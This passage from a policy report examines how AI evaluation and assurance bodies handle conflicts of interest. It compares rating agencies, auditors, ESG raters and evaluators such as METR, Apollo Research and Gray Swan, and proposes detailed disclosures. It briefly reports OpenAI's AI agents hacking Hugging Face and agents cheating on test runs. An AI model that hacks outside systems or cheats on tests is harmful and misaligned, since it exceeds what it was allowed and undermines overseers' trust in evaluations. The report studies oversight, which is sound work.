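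During those days, sales staff repeatedly emailed and telephoned the analysts. S&P's policy allowed this if compliance staff "chaperoned" the exchange by checking emails before passing them on and listening to calls. A compliance official deleted a sentence from one email about the "major ramifications" for S&P's return to that market, but another official sent the analysts the full version. Much the same happened with a second email on 9 August. By then the analysts had worked late into the night and concluded that a special feature of the deal could make up the missing 0.10%. A committee approved the AAA rating that day.

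An internal review group at S&P disagreed with the analysts' judgement but concluded that they had not misapplied the criteria. A final committee, which included new members, approved the rating unanimously. The SEC found that the sales staff had become participants in the rating through the content, urgency and number of their messages, and it did not have to show that they had changed the result. S&P, which had reported the matter itself, neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid $2.5 million and agreed to withdraw the ratings.

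Chaperones can remove a sentence about lost business, but the analysts will still notice that sales staff keep calling. S&P later banned analysts and sales staff from communicating about a new rating from the start of the analysis until the rating's release, except for chaperoned contact with certain senior analytical managers. An AI assurance body could start with that stricter rule. A ban on selling consultancy would not have prevented the pressure, because the issuer was threatening to take away rating work.

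SEC staff examine every registered credit rating agency at least once a year. HousingWire's *Nation's credit rating agencies are put under the SEC's microscope* reports that examinations from 2016 to 2021 found 487 instances of non-compliance, of which 11.5% (about 56) concerned conflicts of interest and 42.3% concerned weak internal supervision. The SEC's *OCR Staff Report* (2025) explains that the law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings. Its examiners therefore do not judge whether ratings are any good, and an agency that separates its analysts well from its sales staff could still produce poor ones.

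### Audit practices at the UK's largest accounting firms

The British approach, called operational separation, puts the wall around a whole business unit. After several large companies collapsed in the 2010s, the UK's competition authority objected that firms whose main business was not auditing were carrying out most big audits. In 2019 it proposed that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC split their audit practices from their other services. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, published principles for doing so in July 2020. CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), from a body that studies audit policy, sets out the main ones:

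- An audit board oversees the practice. Independent non-executives chair it and form the majority.
- Audit work makes up at least 75% of the practice's revenue, and its partners and staff spend most of their time on the practice's work.
- The practice and the rest of the firm charge each other market prices, with no lasting cross-subsidy in either direction.
- Pay rewards high-quality work, and nobody in the practice earns anything for sales passed to other parts of the firm.
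- The firm publishes a separate profit and loss account for the practice.

The audit practice keeps the firm's brand and can still use the firm's tax and valuation specialists. The firms spent the most time deciding which specialists belonged in the practice and what to charge for the others. Before the change, they had not needed formal internal prices for specialists who helped with audits.

The invented body as a whole would fail the 75% test, because assessments bring in $4 million of its $10 million, or 40%. A separate unit containing the assessments and the $1 million training business would pass at 80%, if all the training were of a kind that assessors may sell. Adding the $3 million consultancy would lower the figure to 50%. The non-executives whom CPIA consulted called the threshold arbitrary, and it does not measure independence directly. But it stops a firm from moving its consultants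 into the audit unit and calling that unit separate.

The four firms submitted plans by October 2020 and completed the change by late 2024. In 2022 the government promised legislation to let a new regulator enforce operational separation and, as a reserve power, break the firms up completely. It dropped those plans in January 2026, so the arrangement now depends on the firms' voluntary agreement with the FRC.

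At the end of the transition, the FRC's Sarah Rapson said that audit quality at the four firms had improved notably since 2020, The Accountant reported. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the separation. CPIA lists tougher supervision, new quality standards and heavy investment over the same period, and acknowledges that their effects are difficult to separate. Its favourable verdict is based largely on what the firms and their audit non-executives told it. Some of the non-executives warned against overstating their influence, because the executives who run the audit practices are still mainly responsible for culture and quality.

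According to the non-executives, the separate accounts show that high-quality auditing can pay for itself and that some audit practices outperform the rest of their firms. That weakens the argument that assessors need consultancy income to survive. However, the law requires many companies to buy an audit, and most AI developers face no such requirement.

British auditors can still compete for audit work and profit from it, so operational separation would not have prevented the kind of pressure S&P's analysts faced. An AI assurance body that copied the British model would also need something like the American rule to keep its assessors out of negotiations over their own fees.

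### Separate companies for ESG ratings

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) covers ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. A rating provider may offer consulting and certain other services only through a separate company, according to the European Parliament's *Transparency and integrity of Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) rating activities*. The provider must also document the material risks to its independence and the safeguards it applies. Mondaq's *ESG Ratings Regulation Latest Developments* lists the other restricted activities as credit ratings, audit or assurance, investments, banking, insurance and benchmarks, with limited exceptions.

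The ESG Rating Regulation came into force on 2 January 2025 and has applied since 2 July 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises the rating providers, proposed detailed standards for the separation in its *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025). Five months of supervision is too short to show whether the separation works.

ESMA's *Consulting activities to investors or undertakings* (2026), an official answer dated 10 July, clarifies which consulting must be done by a separate company. The duty covers advice that may affect the independence and impartiality of the ratings, such as advice on sustainability strategy or disclosures that helps a client improve its rating. Advice on tax-efficient structures is too remote to be covered. By the same reasoning, a body that scores developers on safety would have to move its advice on safety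 policies into another company, but could keep an unrelated tax practice.

A separate rating company has its own directors, contracts and accounts, which makes it easier to see who did what. But if the same parent owns both the rating company and the consultancy, it still profits when a rating client buys advice. Legal separation does little good if the parent sets one sales target for both companies.

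### Marketing a certificate alongside consultancy

A body's advertising can undo much of the separation between its assessors and sales staff. Clause 5.2.9 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore prohibits certifiers from marketing their work as linked to a consultancy's, or implying that certification would be "simpler, easier, faster or less expensive" if the client used one.

The clause forbids such claims even when they are true. A good consultant's clients may well pass sooner because they arrive better prepared. But a reader cannot tell good preparation from a friendly arrangement between consultant and certifier, and a client who believes there is such an arrangement will choose the consultant for the wrong reason. A certifier that lists consultants in a directory is not necessarily making the forbidden claim, but it would be if it added that their clients get certificates in half the usual time.

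Outsiders can check compliance with the clause by reading both businesses' websites and brochures. A joint discount or a single order form for advice and certification is a warning sign. The clause covers only management system consultancy, so an AI assurance body should apply the same rule to its software and training. For example, it should not tell a developer that buying its monitoring product will shorten the assessment.

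### Four degrees of separation and their costs

Separate teams are the cheapest and weakest arrangement, and full divestment is the strongest. No published figures show what each would cost an AI assessor. CPIA reports only that the British firms found their change expensive and doubt that smaller firms could carry it out in full. The figures below are therefore assumptions for the invented body. Each of the first three totals includes the cost of the arrangements above it.

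| Arrangement | Main pressure that remains | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Shared senior managers and profits | $225,000 |
| Ring-fenced unit with its own board | The company still gains from other sales | $375,000 |
| Separate legal entity | The owners still gain from both companies | $625,000 |
| Full divestment | The client still pays for the assessment | Profit on $5 million of sales |

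Separate teams would need a commercial manager at $150,000 and a part-time compliance officer at $75,000. A ring-fenced unit would add three outside directors at $30,000 each and $60,000 for separate accounts. A new company would add $250,000 for its own insurance, computer systems and administration. Together these would cost $625,000, almost 16% of the $4 million the body earns from assessments. Borrowing an expert from the other side would also take longer with each step, which could make the assessments worse.

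Divestment here means selling the consultancy and software businesses, which bring in half of the body's income. The body would receive the sale price but lose the yearly profits. If it had $1 million of fixed overheads, they would rise from 10% of its income to 20%. The sale also has to end the body's financial interest in the businesses it sells. If the buyer pays more when the consultancy hits its targets over the next three years, the body still has a reason to keep the consultancy's clients happy. A body can also sell only part of its advisory business, as BSI did with its digital trust consultancy.

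The ranking holds only if each arrangement keeps the protections of the weaker ones. A separate company whose directors all work for the parent, and whose assessors own shares in the parent, is less independent than a ring-fenced unit whose board is mostly outsiders. The invented body earns 60% of its income from other services, so separate teams alone would leave its assessors reporting to people who depend mainly on consultancy and software. A ring-fence would cost $150,000 more a year and give outsiders control over the assessors' pay and promotion. It is probably the best value of the four arrangements, if the body also stops selling the services its assessors would have to judge.

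### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests advanced AI models for deceptive behaviour. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving the non-profit that had hosted it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It expected more demand for its research and evaluations than a non-profit could meet. It also raised seed funding from investors led by 50Y and began building a separate product arm. Philanthropic money continued to support its governance work and part of its research.

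Apollo reserved two board seats for "mission directors" who are independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher. He holds one of three seats, and the second will join when the board grows to six, so mission directors would have a third of the votes before and after the expansion. A British audit board, by contrast, has an independent majority and oversees only the audit practice. Apollo's mission also includes building safety products, so a mission director could sincerely support a sale that made an assessment look less independent. Apollo said it was still working on further governance mechanisms.

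The product is Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* presents it alongside two pilots in which Apollo tested other companies' monitoring systems. Apollo published lessons from a pilot with Anthropic in July 2026 and ran one with OpenAI in September. Apollo therefore offers the same general kind of product as the systems it assessed. That could give it a motive to be harsh on a competing system or gentle with a potential customer, but there is no public evidence that either motive affected its findings. In October Apollo said it was moving away from outside tests of monitors to focus mainly on embedded evaluations, in which its staff work inside a developer.

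Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes the first of these, a pilot in which six of its staff work within OpenAI for four months and prepare two public reports. Apollo also tests OpenAI's models before release, including GPT-6 Astra in September. The same page lists Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under both "Leadership" and "Monitoring & Product", and its head of research under "Science". Hobbhahn therefore appears to oversee both sides, as chief executives do in many small companies. The labels also suggest that the monitoring researchers sit closer to the product team than the scientists who test models do. But the page does not set out reporting lines, and it does not show that Hobbhahn sells Watcher to developers or decides what the evaluators conclude.

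Apollo publishes conflict-of-interest norms, but its January announcement and team page leave out most details of how it separates evaluators from the staff who develop and sell Watcher. Neither page identifies who negotiates evaluation fees or who can change a conclusion. They also do not show whether evaluators own shares that would gain value if Watcher sold well, or whether Watcher's developers can see confidential information from tests of other companies' monitors. Apollo could answer these questions without revealing anything about its clients.

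## Disclosing other business on the assessment report

Someone who reads an assessment of an AI model usually cannot find out what else the developer buys from the assessor. A disclosure on the report, rating or certificate gives readers this information while they are deciding how far to trust the conclusions. Few will look for a policy on the assessor's website at that point, and such a policy tends to cover all clients together. For example, an assessor could truthfully announce that consultancy brings in 30% of its income without revealing that a single developer supplied 30% of that consultancy income and now wants an assessment.

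A disclosure on the report also creates a dated record. The body can change its website at any time, but an insurer that filed the report two years ago still has the original wording and the signatory's name.

The main obstacle to disclosure is that developers often forbid contractors to reveal their contracts. The body should therefore obtain the developer's consent to the disclosure in the assessment contract, before work starts, and decline the assessment if the developer refuses. Disclosure does not make forbidden work acceptable, such as assessing a safeguard that the body designed.

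### What a useful disclosure states

A reader needs to know:

- the fee for the assessment, who paid it, and whether any part depended on the result;
- every other service that the body's group sold to the developer's group, with amounts, dates and a description precise enough to compare with the scope;
- anything the developer gave free, such as computing credits or special access, with an estimated value;
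- shares held by anyone who worked on the assessment, their past jobs with the developer, and any talks about future ones;
- who chose the scope, and what they left out;
- who read the draft, and what they changed or removed;
- any conflict of interest that remains, and which findings it affects.

The body should describe each service precisely, because an entry such as "Advisory services, $900,000" could mean tax planning or writing the procedure under assessment. It should also write "none" where there is nothing to report, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether no conflict exists or nobody checked.

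The disclosure should cover at least the period under assessment, and go back further if the developer still uses something the body supplied. Medical and scientific journals already require authors to disclose past interests. PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

### Platform auditors and credit rating agencies

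European law already requires such disclosures from auditors of very large online platforms. The European Commission's template for audits under the DSA has a heading for independence, under which the auditor must declare its interests, refer to the independence standards it follows, and list attached documents that prove it meets the legal conditions, including the 12-month bars on related services. The template also requires the name, employer and duties of every audit team member.

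The auditor must annex to its report its contract with the platform and any other agreement related to the audit. The report must also describe any changes made to the main contract during the work. If the same firm did the previous audit, it must explain how it kept its assessment objective.

However, the template does not define a "declaration of interests". It does not require amounts, dates or any minimum detail, so a firm could simply state that it is independent. The duty to annex contracts covers only those related to the audit, so an old consultancy contract could go undisclosed. The platform, not the auditor, publishes the report, and the DSA lets it remove confidential information from the public version. Regulators receive the full text, but the fee may be redacted for outside readers.

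Credit rating agencies have a narrower duty, which is harder to meet with a general statement. The EU's Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 forbids them to advise a rated company on its legal structure, assets, liabilities or activities. It allows "ancillary services", such as market forecasts and pricing analysis, but the agency must disclose in the final rating report any it provided to the rated company or a related third party. An agency must also publish the name of any rated company that supplies more than 5% of its annual revenue. Under that rule, the invented body would have had to name the developer that supplied 12% of its revenue.

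In the United States, the SEC's Rule 17g-7 requires a rating agency to provide a form with each rating. The agency must disclose on the form if whoever paid for the rating also paid it for other services in its last financial year. Neither the American nor the European rule expressly requires the agency to disclose the amount, so a $5,000 data subscription and a $5 million contract can look alike. An AI assurance body can disclose its other business with the client on each assessment report, as rating agencies do with each rating, and include the amounts.

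### What AI evaluation reports leave out

AI evaluators have had no such rules, and most of their early reports contained very little about their relationship with the developer. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports, published between 2023 and February 2025, on advanced AI systems. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly it covered nine subjects. The scores did not measure the quality of the evaluators' work, and a report could earn full marks by admitting and justifying an omission.

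The subject called "integrity" covers how evaluators were chosen, what they were paid and what incentives they had. It received the lowest average score.

| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators examined | 1.25 |
| How they examined it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave any details of how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Those details tended to concern people hired to provide a human comparison for the model, not the evaluators. All three reports came from developers, one from Cohere and two from Google. The seven reports in the sample from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero on integrity.

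An evaluator with a zero may have had nothing to hide. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and a government institute has little reason to sell a developer anything. But their reports did not say this, so readers had to know it already. The sample is small, and it ends before the field had its own disclosure standard.

Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an "audit card", a structured summary of who did the work, what they examined, how, with what access, under what incentives and with what outside review. The card can be a section of the report rather than a separate document. It may describe evaluators' backgrounds in aggregate to protect their privacy, which is reasonable for qualifications but too weak for conflicts of interest. For example, "Some team members have worked in industry" could conceal that the lead assessor left the developer six months ago.

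Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that such a card takes time to write and that readers may be unable to verify it. But a false statement in a signed report is easier to punish than an omission that no rule prohibited.

### The AEF-1 standard

The main standard for AI evaluators is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with a report.

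Three of its requirements relate to other business. Under section 2.2, the developer of the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy, and section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation, including ownership stakes held by the developer's competitors. The checklist includes a yes-or-no question on whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor.

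Bak-Coleman objects that this question misses people who have just left the developer, recently finished consulting for it or are discussing a job there. He gives three examples:

- METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 evaluated OpenAI, among others. It credits a researcher who had previously left OpenAI for METR, but its AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- An assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026 included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No".
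- A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to OpenAI's own safety report on the same model.

None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, and in the first two cases a "No" was literally correct. METR disclosed the job talks in its assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, so it appears to have gone further than the checklist required. The general duty in section 2.4 might also cover a recent job or a pending offer. The weakness is in the checklist. Busy evaluators tend to answer only what they are asked, and readers may take a column of reassuring answers as proof that no conflict exists. Replacing "simultaneously" with "in the past four years, or in current discussions" would cover most of what the checklist misses.

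He also objects that section 2.2 does not stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. His example is Goodfire, an AI research company that OpenAI named in November 2026 as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. A minority stake may do little harm, but a reader of a severe report on OpenAI should know about it. Disclosure is a suitable remedy as long as the stake does not give Anthropic control of Goodfire, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic has such control.

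The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more than disclosure from evaluators who work inside a developer. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), its open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that these evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the leading AI companies and should accept no reward contingent on their findings. It also calls on them to be open about their access and the wider terms of the evaluation. Each evaluator is left to decide what counts as "significant". Printing the value of this other business on the report would let readers apply their own threshold.

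Donations raise the same question as sales. Transluce reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. Neither company gave money directly. This disclosure is unusually candid, but the 32% figure would be most useful in a report about Anthropic or one of its rivals, because readers may never open the policy and the donors may own shares whose value depends partly on how safe people think Anthropic's models are.

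### Free access and control over the scope

An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on a developer for access. METR's report on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows how an evaluator can disclose such dependence in the report itself. On the first page of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR states that it took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. It discloses in a footnote that it used free credits worth roughly $400,000 to run its experiments.

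That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for their cheapest audit. The comparison is imperfect, because METR cannot pay salaries with credits and providing them probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. But METR also uses free tokens from AI companies in its research and engineering, so losing them would hurt that work. A report that mentioned only the absence of a fee would leave this out.

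METR also discloses that OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July 2026. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's internal inquiry and planned repairs. Readers can therefore see that the report is evidence about how the agents behaved in those weeks, but very little evidence about whether OpenAI responded well.

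The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and provided fuller records after METR described gaps in what it had received. METR thanked OpenAI and said the extra data greatly strengthened the report, and the thanks seem deserved. But OpenAI could have declined to extend the visit, which shows how much an evaluator without legal powers relies on a developer's goodwill. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for not addressing how the hope of future access might influence current findings. A ban could hardly remove that hope, but disclosing who granted each visit, and when, at least lets readers take it into account.

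METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, likewise promises to say whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. This is the right thing to disclose, since readers can't judge the importance of a missing passage.

### Rankings and charts

A public ranking needs to disclose the assessor's other business with every developer in it, because leniency towards one harms the others. The AI security company Gray Swan launched a public ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its front page shows that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test runs, against 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The page does not state whether OpenAI, Google or any other ranked developer buys anything from Gray Swan, though it links to a separate independence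 policy.

A sentence beside the scores is better than a link at the foot of the page, especially as Gray Swan offers press kits with charts, data and logos for others to republish. A chart republished in a news article will appear without the policy. Each chart could include one short line, such as "In the past two years, Gray Swan sold services to three of the ten developers shown", and the full report could give the names and amounts.

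Two entries in the tracker's list of changes for 2 December show why such notes would help. One is a "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark. The front page does not explain whether the credit is for help from Meta, free computing or something else. The other concerns results for a version of the Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for its own safety-trained models. If this version contains Gray Swan's technology, the company is ranking its own work against other people's, and a note beside the score should disclose this.

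### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate answers. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew more about their value, gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. The researchers disclosed the second incentive to only some of the estimators.

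| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by a further $4.00. Estimators discounted the advice more, but only by an extra $2.67, so their average estimate rose by $1.33. Estimators who knew about the conflict earned less than those who did not, while their advisers earned more.

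The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and that they may also feel less guilty about biased advice once the listener has been warned. An assessor could similarly reason that readers know about the consultancy contract and can allow for it.

The advisers in the experiment were anonymous, had no reputation to protect and faced no penalty for misleading anyone, whereas an AI assessor signs the report and other evaluators may later test the same model. Church and Kuang (2009) added a penalty by letting the people who received advice pay to punish an adviser, and found that disclosure combined with the threat of punishment reduced bias. This suggests disclosure will work better where clients, regulators or other evaluators can act on what they learn.

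In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers avoid the conflict of interest altogether, an option the coin experiment had not offered. More advisers avoided the conflict when they would otherwise have to disclose it. This is the most encouraging result for assurance bodies, because they choose which services to sell. A body that knows the $0.9 million contract will appear on the first page of its report may decide to decline the consultancy work.

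Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that an adviser's disclosure of a conflict of interest made people trust the adviser less but feel more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser dishonest. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. Readers of a published assessment normally decide in private, so they should feel less pressure than a patient sitting opposite a doctor.

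Disclosure may also change very little. In a field experiment with about 1,900 patients at an American hospital system, Rose, Sah and colleagues sent some patients information before an appointment about industry payments to their doctors. These patients learned more about the payments, but their trust in the doctors did not change significantly. They may have judged the payments harmless or not known what to do with the information. Readers of an assessment report may likewise not know what to do with a figure such as "12% of our income" unless the body also explains which conclusions that income might have affected.

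### A vague disclosure and a useful one

Suppose the invented body assesses its developer from 1 July to 30 September 2027, after the 12-month bar has expired. Many bodies would print something like this:

> We may provide other services to organisations we assess. We manage potential conflicts of interest in line with our policies and are committed to independence.

These two sentences could be true, but the body could put them on every report it issues, so a reader learns nothing from them about this developer.

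The version below assumes a fee of $500,000, that the developer paid for both earlier contracts in 2026, and that the body's other income has not changed since then. The other details are invented to show how much precision a reader needs.

| Subject | Disclosure on the report |
|---|---|
| Fee | The developer paid us a fixed fee of $500,000, about 5.4% of our expected income for 2027. No part of it depended on our findings. |
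| Other services | We sold the developer readiness consultancy for $900,000, which ended on 31 March 2026, and staff training for $300,000, which ended on 30 June 2026. Together they made up 12% of our 2026 income. We have sold it nothing else since 1 January 2024. |
| Free access | The developer gave us computing credits worth about $150,000 for our tests. |
| People | One subcontractor worked on the developer's safety tests until 31 December 2026 and holds its shares, worth about $200,000. They explained the format of its logs, but scored no tests and drafted no conclusions. Nobody else on the team has worked for the developer, holds its shares or is discussing a job there. |
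| Scope | We proposed the scope. The developer excluded the AI agents that its own engineers use. We examined events from 1 July 2026 onwards. |
| Editing | The developer read our draft, corrected two dates and removed one description of an attack for security reasons. The removal does not affect our conclusions. We refused its request to soften our finding on monitoring. |
| Remaining conflict | The developer still uses an incident-reporting procedure that our consultants helped to write. An unconnected body examined it in January 2027. Readers should give our findings on incident reporting less weight than the rest of the report. |
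| Future sales | We will not discuss or sell related services to the developer before 1 October 2028. |

A reader can work out from this table that the consultancy ended 15 months before the assessment began, and the training ended 12 months before. An insurer worried about incident reporting knows to ask for the other body's examination. A customer who plans to use the developer's coding agents can see that the report does not cover them. A journalist can ask the developer why it wanted a softer finding on monitoring.

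The row on remaining conflicts is the hardest to write honestly, because the assessment body has to tell a paying client that part of the report is weaker than the rest. A body that has to advise readers to discount most of its findings should not have accepted the work.

The disclosure can also go out of date, because it cannot include sales the body makes after finishing the report. If the body breaks its promise about future sales, or if one of its assessors joins the developer during the same period, it should add a dated note to the published report and tell anyone it sent a copy to.

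A certificate has room for only a sentence or two. The body could print: "In the three years before this certificate, we sold the holder other services worth $1.2 million, including consultancy on procedures covered by the certificate." A reference number would lead readers to the full table. If the holder displays only a badge on its website, the badge should link to that table rather than the body's home page.

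## Writing and testing a published independence statement

A standing independence statement sets out how an assessor earns its money, what it will refuse to do and who settles hard cases. It is a promise that covers every current and future client, whereas the disclosure on a single report covers only what the assessor had sold to that developer by the time it signed. Readers can use the disclosures to check whether the assessor keeps its promise. For example, if a body promises to wait 12 months after selling consultancy to a developer before assessing that developer, readers can check the dates on its next report.

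Clients can use the statement to choose an assessor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the qualities Anthropic looks for, meaning that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that publishes its largest client's share of its income has already provided some of the information needed to judge this. Accreditors also use such documents as evidence. The Indian accreditor NABCB's checklist has a column in which the certifier must name the document and clause that meets each requirement, and another for the accreditor's verdict.

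Journalists read independence statements when someone accuses an evaluator of bias. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the research on AI safety. A reporter checking that charge needs a list of the evaluator's donors.

An assessment body's own staff may need the statement most. Suppose a developer that the body has just assessed offers it $400,000 for advice on incident reporting. If the body has no written rule, staff who want to decline have to persuade their colleagues to turn down the money. A rule published a year earlier would let them simply send the developer a link, and the developer could see that the refusal was not a negotiating tactic.

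### What certifiers must make public

Clause 8.1.1 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to publish its impartiality policy without being asked. The certifier must also publish five other kinds of information, including how it audits, how it grants and withdraws certificates, and how it handles complaints and appeals.

Clause 5.2.2 of the standard requires the policy to state that the certifier understands why impartiality matters, manages conflicts of interest and ensures objectivity. A certifier could meet this requirement in one sentence. The useful detail is in the certifier's documented analysis of threats to its impartiality. Clause 8.1 does not require the certifier to publish this analysis, so an accreditor will see it but a customer of the certified company normally will not.

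Two other parts of clause 8.1 are more useful to outsiders. Clause 8.1.2 requires a certifier to tell anyone who asks whether a particular certificate is valid, which standard and activities it covers, and where the client is, although the certifier may limit access in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. A journalist who suspects that a certifier is approving its sister company's consultancy clients can take names from the consultancy's advertisements and ask the certifier about each one. Clause 8.1.3 requires anything the certifier tells clients or the market to be accurate and not misleading. A certifier that secretly sells consultancy while publishing a policy against it therefore breaks two rules, and the false policy may be the easier breach to prove.

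Evaluators that test AI models without certifying management systems fall outside this standard, though AEF-1 imposes a similar duty on those that adopt it.

### Why METR, Apollo and SecureBio chose different rules

METR relies on donations and says that this independent funding has let it pursue the research it considers most promising and helps keep its work accurate. But in an earlier fundraising appeal, it said that it competes with AI developers for researchers and that the amount it raises limits how many it can hire. It added that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", because developers gave it free access to their models, in several cases for research unrelated to any evaluation.

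METR's rule on donations has become stricter. In the appeal, it was open to gifts from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to its current About page, METR accepts no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

METR also has a longer conflict-of-interest policy, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its central test. Staff write down the full details of each conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether publishing all of it would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust" in the result. Staff therefore have to set out the facts before judging them, but METR's own staff are still guessing what an outsider would think, and in close cases they could ask an outsider instead.

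Apollo takes the opposite view of payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an industry like other established ones and that evaluators deserve fair pay. Apollo therefore generally asks clients for the market value of its work, at least until the field develops something better. It also has four rules:

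- It takes no work for which the pay depends on the outcome.
- It accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organisation out of that organisation's evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The second rule is a sensible addition to market pricing, because a developer that pays $300,000 for an evaluation and then donates $2 million has in effect paid $2.3 million for it. But outsiders cannot judge whether a price is fair without knowing it, and the norms include no commitment to publish fees.

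SecureBio sits between the two, asking some companies to pay for their assessments and accepting no funding for other assessments. It doesn't explain how it decides. Every public report must disclose whether SecureBio received money, and it never accepts funding that depends on results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot redact unfavourable findings. SecureBio says it publishes these practices because openness helps keep independent assessment credible.

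Under these policies, each evaluator stands to lose something different if the developer goes elsewhere. If an assessment costs $200,000 to carry out, an evaluator that charges $260,000 loses $60,000 of profit. One that charges only its costs loses no profit but still has to pay any permanent staff it hired for the work. One that charges nothing loses no income, though it might lose free credits that its other research depends on. METR's approach removes the most obvious pressure and is the best of the three for an evaluator that can raise enough in donations. Many can't, and for them a published price is better than a discount that the developer could later treat as a favour to be returned.

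### Eight questions for any statement

Someone who has to judge an independence statement can ask:

1. Which services does the body refuse to sell to organisations it assesses?
2. How many months must pass between a sale and an assessment, in each direction?
3. Do the rules cover parents, subsidiaries and sister companies on both sides?
4. What shares may assessors and their families hold?
5. Who decides a disputed case?
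6. What exceptions does the body allow?
7. When did the body last change the statement, and what did it change?
8. How could an outsider discover a breach?

An independence statement is clear enough on a question if two strangers would use it to decide the same case the same way. "We avoid material conflicts" is too vague, because one reader would exclude an assessor who owns $5,000 of a developer's shares and another would not.

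The table applies the questions to METR's About page, Apollo's norms and SecureBio's principles. METR and SecureBio refer readers to fuller conflict-of-interest policies, and Apollo describes its four rules as some details of an internal policy. An organisation marked "Not stated" may therefore still have a rule.

| Question | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden services | Not stated | Not stated by type; refuses contingent fees and work that misrepresents its research | Not stated by type; refuses contingent funding |
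| Periods in months | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Affiliates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Staff equity | Not stated | Excludes people with a financial interest | Not stated; discloses "other potential conflicts" |
| Who decides | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exceptions | Admits free tokens; promises to disclose conflicts it cannot remove | "Generally" charges market value; grounds for exceptions not stated | Takes funding for some work; grounds not stated |
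| Date and change log | Not stated for its funding rules | Dated 26 November 2025; change log not stated | Promises a time-stamped change log |
| Could an outsider catch a breach? | Partly, from its reports and tax returns | Not from the norms alone | Partly, because a report with no line on funding would break the rule |

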